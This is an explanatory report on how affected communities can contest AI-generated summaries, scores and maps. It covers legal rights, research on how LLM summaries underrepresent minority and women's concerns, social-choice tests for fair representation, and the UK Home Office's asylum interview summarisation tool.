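# How affected communities can contest AI-generated summaries, scores and maps of their situation

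## What is an AI synthesis of people's situation, and what does it take to contest one?

Officials have long worked from condensed accounts of people, such as case files, consultation reports and census maps, and AI systems now produce some of these accounts. An AI synthesis is a summary, score, map or report that an AI system produces about people, from their words or from data about them. The represented people are the people it describes, whether or not they supplied any of the material. Contestation is an explicit demand that whoever made or uses the synthesis justify, correct or withdraw it, or compensate someone for it. Contestability is the degree to which the system and the institution around it allow such a demand to change anything.

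### Three kinds of synthesis

Some syntheses condense one person's testimony or record. Britain's Home Office, for instance, has tried a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Applicants know what they said, so they could spot a mistake in the summary, but only if they saw it.

Other syntheses condense what many people said. For its national AI strategy, Canada's government asked the public 26 questions and got more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The ministry in charge sorted the responses with several large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text), had staff review the results at several stages, and published summaries as "What We Heard". Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined two of these summaries, each six sentences long. Someone who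 took part can check those sentences against their own reply, but can't tell whether they are fair to everyone else's.

A third kind is a score or map that a system infers from data. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts consult, estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the tool's opacity was a problem but upheld its use (Stewart, 2026, *Beyond Explanation*). The opacity came partly from commercial secrecy. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a Legal Aid defence lawyer in New York describes how courts regularly deny defendants the information they need to cross-examine computer-derived evidence, on the ground that it is a trade secret.

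### Why a synthesis is harder to challenge than a decision

People usually learn of a decision from a letter that gives the outcome, a date and often an address for appeals. A synthesis has its effect earlier, when whoever will write that letter reads it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker reads an AI summary and then refuses a claim, a human has made the decision, so the right may not apply. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) raises the question of whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. For most of the syntheses discussed here, it is unclear whether the right applies to the decisions they inform.

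People represented in a synthesis also tend not to know it exists. Even when people can see what happened to them, many don't object. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users, in which 245 people chose not to appeal after a platform acted against them. Some did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. Those users at least knew that their post or account was gone, whereas a resident whose comment is left out of a summary isn't told.

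Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but a sentence such as "residents of the district are broadly satisfied" describes no one in particular, so it is unclear who can contest it. Contesting a synthesis is harder still when the people it describes supplied none of the material. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) used language models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to turn 1,117 documents about 13 emergencies, such as agency bulletins and news stories, into reports for aid workers. Five experts from UNICEF and the organisation Data Friendly Space advised on the design and helped to judge the output. What the reports say about the people living through the emergencies comes from documents that others wrote. A newer model would probably write better reports from the same documents, but it would not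 give those people any more standing to object. For similar reasons, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, calls for several variations on a group right to contest AI.

Omission is the hardest problem, because a summary can leave out someone's concern without containing a false sentence for them to correct. Suppose a council asks 400 residents about closing a bus route, and the 40 who use wheelchairs write about ramps. An AI system condenses the replies into eight points, none about ramps. All eight may be true. If the points divided the replies evenly, each would represent 50 people, so a concern shared by 40 can be left out simply because too few people raised it.

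Some people who work on public participation are more hopeful. Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits AI synthesis tools, including those behind the state programme Engaged California, with turning thousands of contributions into themes while preserving minority positions. That may well be achievable, but it did not happen automatically in Canada. Mahajan measured how close in meaning each reply on trustworthy AI came to the nearest sentence of the official summary, and counted people as excluded if their replies scored far below the average. By this measure, the summary excluded 88% of the 193 people who expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, but none of the 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. The scores are computer estimates and will misjudge some replies, but misjudgement alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that large. Mahajan's wider point is that a summary can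 pass every check for invented facts and still leave out people who disagree.

### Five things a working mechanism needs

What would the 40 wheelchair users need in order to get ramps into the council's summary? Roughly this:

1. Notice: someone tells them that the synthesis exists and that the council is using it.
2. Access to the output and to the sources behind it.
3. Someone entitled to object.
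4. A reviewer with power to change the output.
5. A correction that reaches everyone who used the output.

No single work gives the list in this form. Stewart comes closest, with a taxonomy of five ways contestation fails: people get no reason, a reason they cannot check, evidence but no forum, a forum with no standards, or a ruling that changes nothing. The rest of the list comes from constitutional law, data protection and design research.

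Notice has the longest history. *Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, traces it to the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, under which the Supreme Court requires "notice reasonably calculated" to tell interested parties that something is pending. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists missing notice among the failures that have kept people from challenging government algorithms. In the contestation procedure that Lyons and colleagues drew up, people are told about the decision and that they can contest it. For the bus route, the council would have to say before the vote that a model wrote the eight points and that councillors will have those points in front of them when they vote.

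A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has been given an explanation of sorts, but she cannot verify the number or test what would have changed it. Stewart studied access to evidence in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got at least partial access to the evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they got none. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly account for much of this difference, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases counted access as "partial" if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could be counted as having access because it was strong. The figures are decent evidence that people without access get stuck, but only weak evidence that giving them access would make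 them win.

For a summary, access has to include traceability, the ability to follow each statement back to its source. The reports by Decostanzi and colleagues provide this by citing source passages. But citations lead from the output to the sources, so nothing in the council's eight points leads to a reply about ramps. To find an omission, somebody has to start from the replies and check what happened to each one, as Mahajan's method does.

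The legal literature on who may object starts from the individual. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a personal right modelled on due process. Almada's broader definition also lets third parties seek intervention, so a disability organisation could object as well as a passenger. For Lyons and colleagues, policy has to settle in advance who may object, what they can contest and who answers for it.

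The requirement for a human reviewer also comes from Almada, who says a contestable system must at minimum let people effectively seek human intervention. A human reviewer is a weak safeguard on their own. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A council officer who can forward an email but cannot edit the consultation report lacks the necessary authority. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds impartiality and published timelines.

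A correction needs to reach beyond the one case or copy it fixes. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks kept suspending Native Americans with names like Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his account name back. Many others appealed too, but the system didn't change until the community took the story to the press. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case. Abiri argues that remedies should fix both outcomes and rules. Neither work quite covers the copies already in circulation. The closest source is Article 19 of the GDPR, which requires whoever corrects personal data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 19 doesn't apply to a list of eight points about a bus route, because the list isn't personal data. The transport department may have written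 its plan from that list before the council adds a ninth point.

### How the research developed

Vaccaro and colleagues trace contestability to early systems that let experts negotiate with the software or correct it. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues applied the idea to a system that evaluated psychotherapists' work. The therapists were both expert users and the people being assessed. The designers wanted them to be able to correct errors and record disagreement, in case someone used the output as "a blunt assessment tool".

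Almada brought the argument into law and argued for contestability by design, which means that people should be able to challenge the choices behind a system at every stage of its life, because an appeal against a finished decision comes late. Vaccaro and colleagues ran nine workshops in which 33 participants from groups harmed by platforms' content moderation (artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour) designed ways to contest it. Their designs mostly aimed for more representation, better communication and more compassion towards users. Because small groups sketched these designs and did not test them, they are evidence of what people want but not of what works.

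Kaminski and Urban set out the legal options in the same year. A right to contest can be a rule, which fixes the notice, deadlines and form of complaint in advance, or a standard, which declares the right and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it. It can also be purely procedural or include substantive grounds on which a challenge succeeds. Article 22 is closer to a standard, since it names a right to contest but does not specify how the review should run, which leaves much of the procedure to the organisation being challenged.

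Alfrink and colleagues then combined earlier papers into a framework of five system features and six development practices. They define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle, in a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people who control the system. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) restates this definition, but says that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners would struggle to apply it as it stood.

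Later work has mostly focused on that weakness. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, found a gap between this research and how contestation happens in practice, especially in marginalised communities. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) recommends paying less attention to system features and more to why people object and to the culture of the organisations that receive their objections.

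Nearly all of this research concerns decisions about individuals, such as a removed post or a refused loan. Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) deals with synthesis directly. Noveck starts from the premise that AI has made it cheap for governments to process what the public tells them, and that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. She therefore proposes five criteria for AI-assisted listening: fidelity to what people said, preservation of plurality and disagreement, traceability to the underlying evidence, contestability by the people represented, and a clear connection to consequential decisions. The first two describe a good summary, and the next two help people find out when a summary is bad. The connection to decisions is the main addition to the earlier research, and it matters because the wheelchair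 users could otherwise get their ninth point into a document that no councillor ever opens.

### What contestation is not

An institution starts a consultation, picks the questions, and usually has no obligation to change its answer in response. For example, the council consults its 400 residents when it asks them about the bus, and some of them contest the summary when they write back to demand that it mention ramps. People who contest something address someone and seek an outcome, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) codes its cases by both addressee and outcome.

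User feedback, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, has neither. The company that receives it may ignore it, and the person who clicked has no claim to a reply.

People also evade systems. Artists told journalists that they censor their own work to avoid losing their social media accounts, and over a fifth of Tumblr's users left when it began to flag adult content aggressively. Computer scientists study a related response called recourse, which means finding changes a person could make to get a better result from a model, such as paying off a debt before applying again. Unlike contestation, which leaves open that the model's result is wrong, recourse in this narrow sense treats the result as correct and requires the person to change.

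Alignment feedback, which is easily confused with these terms, consists of human judgements of AI outputs that developers use to train or adjust a model's behaviour. Typically, a person marks the better of two answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. An objection to a synthesis could be used this way without giving the people who objected a remedy. If the 40 wheelchair users' complaint reached only the developer, a later model might include ramps when it summarises another town's consultation, but this council could still vote on its eight points.

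## How do AI summaries misrepresent groups, and how can a group prove it?

Every summary leaves things out, so a missing concern does not by itself prove unfair treatment. A group that wants to contest a summary needs something to compare it with, such as how well the summary covers everyone else, or a rule set in advance for how large a group must be to be mentioned.

### Do summaries cover minority views less well?

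*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring how well AI summaries reflect what people think. The researchers put ten questions to US residents, 300 people per question, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions asked for a position, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. Five language models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of the opinions. Another 4,500 people, six to a summary, wrote down their own view and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

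- representativeness, or how far it reflected their own perspective
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or whether they would accept policymakers using it

The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score, 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

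To find minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the Trump administration's tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI has changed people's lives. When the researchers instead used a computer to pick out the opinions that were most unusual in meaning, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across the ten original questions it was 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so the minority's small size can't explain the gap.

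One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on this scale, so the average gap of 0.0364 is about three-tenths of a point, and the largest gap on tariffs is about two-thirds of a point. The average gap is small for any one person, but it is half the distance between the best and worst of the 18 models. It also hardly varied between models of very different sizes, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. Stronger models released since then may do better, but these results give no reason to think that capability alone closes the gap.

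Some of the gap is probably fair. One of the opinions the computer flagged came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a short summary of 1,000 replies should leave out. The people who called themselves a minority were mostly not the people the computer flagged (the overlap was under 10%), and they often wrote that they were unsure, which leaves less to report in a summary. The scoring model's ratings also correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and it may give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. I would treat the result as good evidence of a modest general tendency.

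A group can learn what happened in its own consultation only if somebody runs the measurement on the actual replies, as Mahajan did in Canada.

An experiment in the appendix to the DeliberationBank study found no bias from the order of the input, although the study's introduction lists such bias among the models' faults. When GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, their summaries represented comments near the end no worse than those near the start. A group that replied late and was misrepresented would therefore do better to look for another explanation.

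Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help very large groups deliberate, partly by summarising thousands of contributions. They still call preserving minority perspectives in those summaries a "non-trivial demand".

### What an accuracy score can hide

The UK government has judged Consult, a tool from its Incubator for AI team, mainly by how often the tool agrees with officials. Consult first finds themes across all the replies to a question, and officials edit and approve the list. A language model then attaches themes from that list to each reply.

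*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Six expert reviewers divided the more than 2,000 responses between them and checked every label Consult had assigned. They changed nothing in 60% of cases, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1.

F1 combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer agrees with, and recall (R), the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so F1 is high only if both are high. Suppose a reviewer attaches themes A, B and C to a reply and Consult attaches A and B. Precision is 1, recall is two-thirds, and F1 is 0.8. Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each reply and averaged the scores.

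An average like this can hide a tool's failure on a small group. Suppose the list of themes for the 400 replies about the bus route omits ramps. The tool labels 360 replies perfectly, scoring 1 on each, but gets nothing right for the 40 replies from wheelchair users, scoring 0 on each. The average is still 0.90, well above Consult's 0.76. If those 40 people also complained about fares and the tool labelled that correctly, each of their replies would score 0.67 and the average would rise to 0.97, even though the list would still omit ramps.

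Something similar may have happened in Scotland. Reviewers could tick "Other" when someone gave a reason that wasn't on the list. They used the label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

Reviewers used "Other" for missing themes, but also for general negativity and sometimes by mistake. They said afterwards that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before the final one. A group that obtained the longer list could use it to show that the system had found its concern and that a later step dropped it.

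The government still has a decent case for the tool. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that analysing some 500 consultations a year takes officials 75,000 days and costs £20 million. Analysts working by hand usually draw their themes from a sample of replies, whereas Consult uses all of them. The Scottish reviewers also thought the tool made them less likely to project their own expectations. Human reviewers don't always agree either. In an earlier evaluation, two of them scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

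The government mainly argues that the disagreements barely affected which themes ranked highest. Depending on the question, themes moved between 0.4 and 1.25 places on average when reviewers corrected the labels, and no question had more than one theme that moved more than two places. This is reassuring about the themes on the list, but the rankings would look just as stable if Consult had missed a whole group and its themes had never been listed. The reviewers also saw Consult's labels before they decided and took a median of 23 seconds per response, which probably made them more likely to agree.

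A later evaluation avoids part of this problem by comparing Consult with two groups of reviewers. It used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. This is fairly strong evidence that Consult applies a given list of themes about as consistently as people do. The announcement also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This is much weaker evidence, because it is easier to agree with either of two groups than with one in particular.

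The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking it. The Independent Water Commission (2025) explains that the AI-assisted analysis covered open answers to the questionnaire, while its policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaigning organisations sent in their own format. For one question, which 361 people answered, the published summary lists only the top five themes. The fifth appeared in 9% of answers, so about 30 people could have shared a sixth concern without it appearing in the list.

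The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests of Consult on a small number of live consultations and a wider rollout planned for 2027. The government expects to use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, although they would still review the themes. That would save most of the labour, but it would also remove the step in which people in Scotland ticked "Other" 793 times.

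### Testing two records that differ only in gender

A summary can also mention everyone's problems but describe some people's more vaguely. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this in care notes about 617 older people from a London council. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each note with the person's gender switched and everything else unchanged. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The test used a standard called counterfactual fairness, which says that a system treats someone fairly if its output would be the same if they belonged to another group but were otherwise unchanged.

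Llama 3 met this standard on every measure, but Google's Gemma did not. Given the same facts, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that Mrs Smith had "subsequent health complications". Its summaries used terms for physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and terms for mental health 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women. The word "disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them about men. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses. The differences therefore came mostly from leaving out women's conditions.

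Gaps of 5% and 8% in word counts are modest, but councils allocate care according to need, and a social worker may well act faster for the man with three named illnesses. Rickman did not measure whether that happens. The models were small ones from 2024, with two older models as benchmarks, and the notes were no longer than 500 words. Rickman also cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text. Finding no bias in one model on one task is therefore weak evidence that another model or task will be free of it, so a council would need to test the system it uses.

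Mrs Smith could not have discovered any of this from her own summary, because the phrase "health complications" is true. The evidence comes from the comparison. An organisation that represents older women could make the same comparison using invented notes and Rickman's published code, if the council disclosed which model it uses and what instructions it gives the model.

This method works for characteristics that should make no difference to the summary. Rickman had to exclude notes that mentioned, for example, a mastectomy, because switching the gender would have changed the situation. The wheelchair users on the bus route, by contrast, want the summary to show that they need ramps and most other passengers don't.

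### How large must a group be to earn a mention?

Choosing a few opinions to stand for many is much like electing a committee, with opinions as the candidates, so voting theory offers a test of whether a summary represents a group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes this test, called justified representation. If a summary reduces the views of n people to k points, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same opinion, at least one person must approve of at least one of those points. The threshold is n/k because n people can be divided into k groups of that size, so each group has a fair claim to one point.

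With 400 replies and eight points, the threshold is 400/8 = 50. The 40 wheelchair users are too few to meet it, so the council can leave out ramps without failing the test. With nine points the threshold is 44.4, which is still too high, but with ten it is exactly 40 and they qualify. Because the number of points decides whether this group has a claim, the group has good reason to argue about it before anyone writes the summary.

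Proving a violation takes only counting:

1. Write the missing point, such as "Stops on this route need ramps."
2. Ask everyone who replied whether they approve of it, and of each point in the summary.
3. Count the people who approve of the missing point and of nothing in the summary.
4. If there are at least n/k of them, the summary fails.

Nobody has to see inside the AI system to do this. They do need people's approvals, which most consultations don't collect.

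The test is very easy to pass. If one of the 40 wheelchair users approves of a point about keeping evening buses, the count drops to 39 and the ten-point summary passes even if it doesn't mention ramps. Most people approve of something bland, so a bland summary is fairly likely to pass. Hafid and colleagues point out that if the task is to choose seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy the condition, and the other five can be anything.

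*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a stricter version, balanced justified representation. It assigns each person to one point and gives every point an equal share of people, so 40 each if the summary has ten points. It also replaces approval with a rating of how well a statement captures the person's view. Here u(i, s) is person i's rating of statement s, and w(i) is the point assigned to person i. The summary passes if there is an equal assignment w under which no group of n/k people all rate some statement s at or above a level t, so u(i, s) ≥ t, while each rates their own assigned point below t, so u(i, w(i)) < t.

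Under this version, mild approval of evening buses is no longer enough for the summary to pass. If all 40 wheelchair users say the ramp statement captures their view "excellently", at least one of them must have a point that does so too. The test is still easy to pass, because one satisfied member is enough. Failure is also harder to prove, because the council can try a different assignment. Hafid and colleagues warn that exact checks become impractical in very large consultations. A council that relies on this test should publish its assignment so that people can challenge it.

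The stricter version also guards against giving a small group too much space. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A summary that gives each side a sentence of equal length passes the original test, although readers would think opinion was evenly split. The stricter version requires the majority view to fill nine-tenths of the space.

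### Building a summary that passes

Generative social choice tries to build these guarantees into the writing of the summary. The method of Fish and colleagues gives a language model two jobs: to write new statements, and to predict how each person would rate them from what that person has already said. With 100 people and five statements, it runs like this:

1. Find a statement and 20 people such that even the least satisfied of the 20 rates it as highly as possible.
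2. Add the statement to the summary and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80, and so on until five statements cover everyone.

Fish and colleagues proved that if the model does both jobs perfectly, the result always satisfies balanced justified representation. The guarantee holds against every statement anyone could have written, including ones nobody submitted.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted people's ratings, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. It was also poor at working out which people might agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group people and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

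In August 2024, the researchers used the method to summarize 100 US residents' views about abortion in five statements, then asked a second sample of 100, whose views weren't in the summary, to rate them. When the researchers matched each statement to 20 people, 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Giving GPT-4o all the responses and asking for five statements did almost as well: 78 people gave one of the same two ratings, and three rated their statement below "well". The researchers also looked for dissatisfied groups whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other summary. The largest such group had five people for their method and nine for the simple prompt. A violation requires 20. On this familiar topic with well-known positions, the elaborate method did only slightly better than the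 simple prompt.

Boehmer and colleagues found a bigger difference on other material. They again used GPT-4o, this time to summarise three sets of drug reviews and 41 people's comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and measured what share of a sample of alternative statements exposed a violation. The share ranged from 5% to 19% for their method and from 13% to 65% for a single prompt containing everyone's text. However, GPT-4o also estimated the ratings behind these figures, so no participant has confirmed them.

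The paper also proposes counting words instead of points, which would help the wheelchair users considerably. If the council allows 200 words for 400 people, the 40 wheelchair users can claim 20 words, one for every two people. That is plenty for a sentence about ramps, and their claim no longer depends on whether the council chose eight points or ten.

Boehmer and colleagues also calculated how the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best statement would get, a group has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to keep its guarantee, so a 20-word sentence would take 50 people. If the model's predicted ratings can be off by one level, a group may end up as much as two levels less satisfied than the exact rule allows.

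A simpler option is to select from the replies people wrote. Hafid and colleagues compared several ways to do this on data from Remesh, a platform where participants vote on each other's opinions. No method was best on every criterion, but one that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied opinions was the best compromise for selecting up to about five replies. Selecting real replies also makes each point easy to trace, because it comes directly from a participant.

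The most useful idea for contesting a summary is what Fish and colleagues call "trust, but verify". Before anyone adopts an AI summary, participants vote on its statements alongside statements that other participants propose. If a proposed statement exposes a violation, the summary is rejected, and the organisers either run the process again or choose a set of statements that passes. A single wheelchair user could submit the sentence about ramps, and the votes would show whether enough people supported it. Fish and colleagues suggested this for high-stakes uses but did not try it in their pilot.

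### What the test cannot settle

Justified representation is based on how many people share a concern, not how much each of them stands to lose. Suppose closing the bus route means a ten-minute walk for 50 people, and the replacement stops have no ramps, so 40 others can't travel at all. In an eight-point summary, justified representation would guarantee a mention for the 50 but not the 40. To protect the 40, the council would need a separate rule, such as listing every concern about disability or safety, however few people raise it.

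The test also doesn't correct for how the replies were gathered. Of the Independent Water Commission's 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through organised campaigns, leaving 1,769 from everyone else, including regulators, water companies and unaffiliated members of the public. A group would need more than 5,000 people to be guaranteed a point in a ten-point summary, so all of these together would not be guaranteed one. The Commission avoided this by reporting some campaigns separately and reading long submissions one by one, but it used its own judgement, not a formula, to decide whose views to weigh and how.

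People who never replied don't count towards n. If the council ran its consultation through an online form that some disabled residents couldn't use, and only 15 wheelchair users replied, a ten-point summary without ramps would pass the test easily.

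## Can a person see and correct what an AI has written about them?

Checking a summary of one's own interview should be easier than checking a summary of a whole consultation. But asylum claimants in Britain cannot do it, because the Home Office, the ministry that decides their claims, neither tells them that an AI system has summarised their interview nor shows them the summary.

### From interview to decision

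The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) fits into a claim like this:

1. A caseworker interviews the claimant about what they fled and what they fear. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more.
2. The tool gives the transcript to a large language model, with instructions that the Home Office has refused to publish.
3. The model writes a short summary, with no references to the places in the transcript that it draws on.
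4. The caseworker deciding the claim reads the summary. The rules require them to read the transcript and all the other evidence too.
5. The caseworker grants or refuses asylum.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) names the older GPT-4. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, which would probably make fewer factual mistakes but would still have to leave out most of a 50-page transcript.

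As *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out, asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't correct the AI summary that a caseworker may read first.

### What the pilot tested

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of ACS in 2024. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool reported spending 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript.

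Specialists read every summary before any caseworker did and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Of the 26 caseworkers who used the remaining summaries and answered a survey, 23% (apparently six people) said they were not fully confident in them. That sample is too small to justify much beyond surveying more users.

The Home Office also concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they thought were faulty. The trial therefore tested how caseworkers decide using screened summaries, but almost nobody has screened the summaries since the rollout.

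The measure of decision quality is doubtful too. It comes from Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. The borders inspectorate calculated from Calibre records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025 (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). The Home Office's own analysis gave 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

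### Where "45 of 203" comes from

Norris, the minister then responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. In another answer, dated the same day as the first, Norris described the tool as "not yet fully operational".

The figure in press reports, 45 failures among 203 checked summaries, comes from the Home Office's own sampling after the rollout. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which describes the full October report, gives the failure rate as 22%. Illingworth traced the counts to a freedom of information disclosure, in which 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 unexplained.

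The 56 summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, and 30 failed again. That is 15% of the original 203, and it is the safer figure to quote because those summaries failed both reviews.

Both figures are well above the pilot's 9%. If the true rate were still 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain about 18 failures, and fewer than one sample in a hundred would contain 30 or more. But it isn't clear that the sample was random, and the two checks measured different things. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. Under the later rule, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if reviewers find it not useful for getting to know the case, or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A summary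 that left out a claimant's torture could therefore pass if the reviewer still found it useful.

The sample is tiny next to the number of claims. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote between April and July 2026, but four months at its average of 17,515 cases a month would be about 70,000, so specialists checked about 0.3%. If 15% of all the summaries were unfit for use, that would be around 10,500 people's cases. This figure is a rough estimate based on another, but the Home Office could settle it by publishing the real number of summaries and checking a larger random sample.

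Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email. According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months. Given the sampling results, the number is probably low because caseworkers don't notice most faults or don't report them. A caseworker who suspects a mistake has to search the transcript for it, because the summary has no references. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some of the caseworkers who used it said the lack of references was why it saved them little time.

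### The argument that claimants must see the summary

When an MP asked whether people would be told that AI was used in their case, Norris described testing and training in general terms, then said that the Home Office releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants and that AI had not changed this. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants are "not specifically told". The tool is also missing from the public register where departments list their algorithms, although the Home Office says it is completing records retrospectively.

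Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the organisation published in March 2026, argues that this secrecy is probably unlawful. Its authors are three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their main argument concerns procedural fairness, the common-law rule that public bodies must follow a fair process when they decide about people. It runs roughly as follows:

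1. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, so the law demands an especially fair process.
2. ACS writes new text about the claimant's evidence, and some of that text will be wrong.
3. The claimant gave the evidence and is well placed to correct it.
4. Fairness therefore requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI, explain how, and give them the summary.

The third step matters most, because nobody is better placed than claimants to notice that a summary of their own interview has the wrong year for an arrest. They can't do much about a mistake in the Home Office's reading of conditions in their country, which the companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, helps caseworkers look up. Showing claimants the summary would also take little extra work, since the tool has already written it.

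The barristers also make arguments that do not depend on notice. Caseworkers must consider everything relevant to a claim, so relying on a summary that omits relevant evidence may make their decision legally irrational. A decision based on a false summary may also rest on a material error of fact. The barristers also argue that the Home Office had a duty to make reasonable enquiries into the tools' accuracy and possible bias, and into alternatives, before adopting them.

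A campaigning organisation commissioned this advice, which relies on what was public in February 2026. A judge might accept some of it and still hold that claimants need to see only the transcript. The barristers are fairly restrained, though. They accept that AI can lawfully help with asylum claims if the safeguards are good enough, and they doubt that courts would enforce the government's AI Playbook as a whole, even though it tells departments to make people aware of AI systems and how to challenge them.

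### Is it enough that a caseworker decides?

The Home Office replies that people make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", as Bot Mutiny reports. Norris adds that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document.

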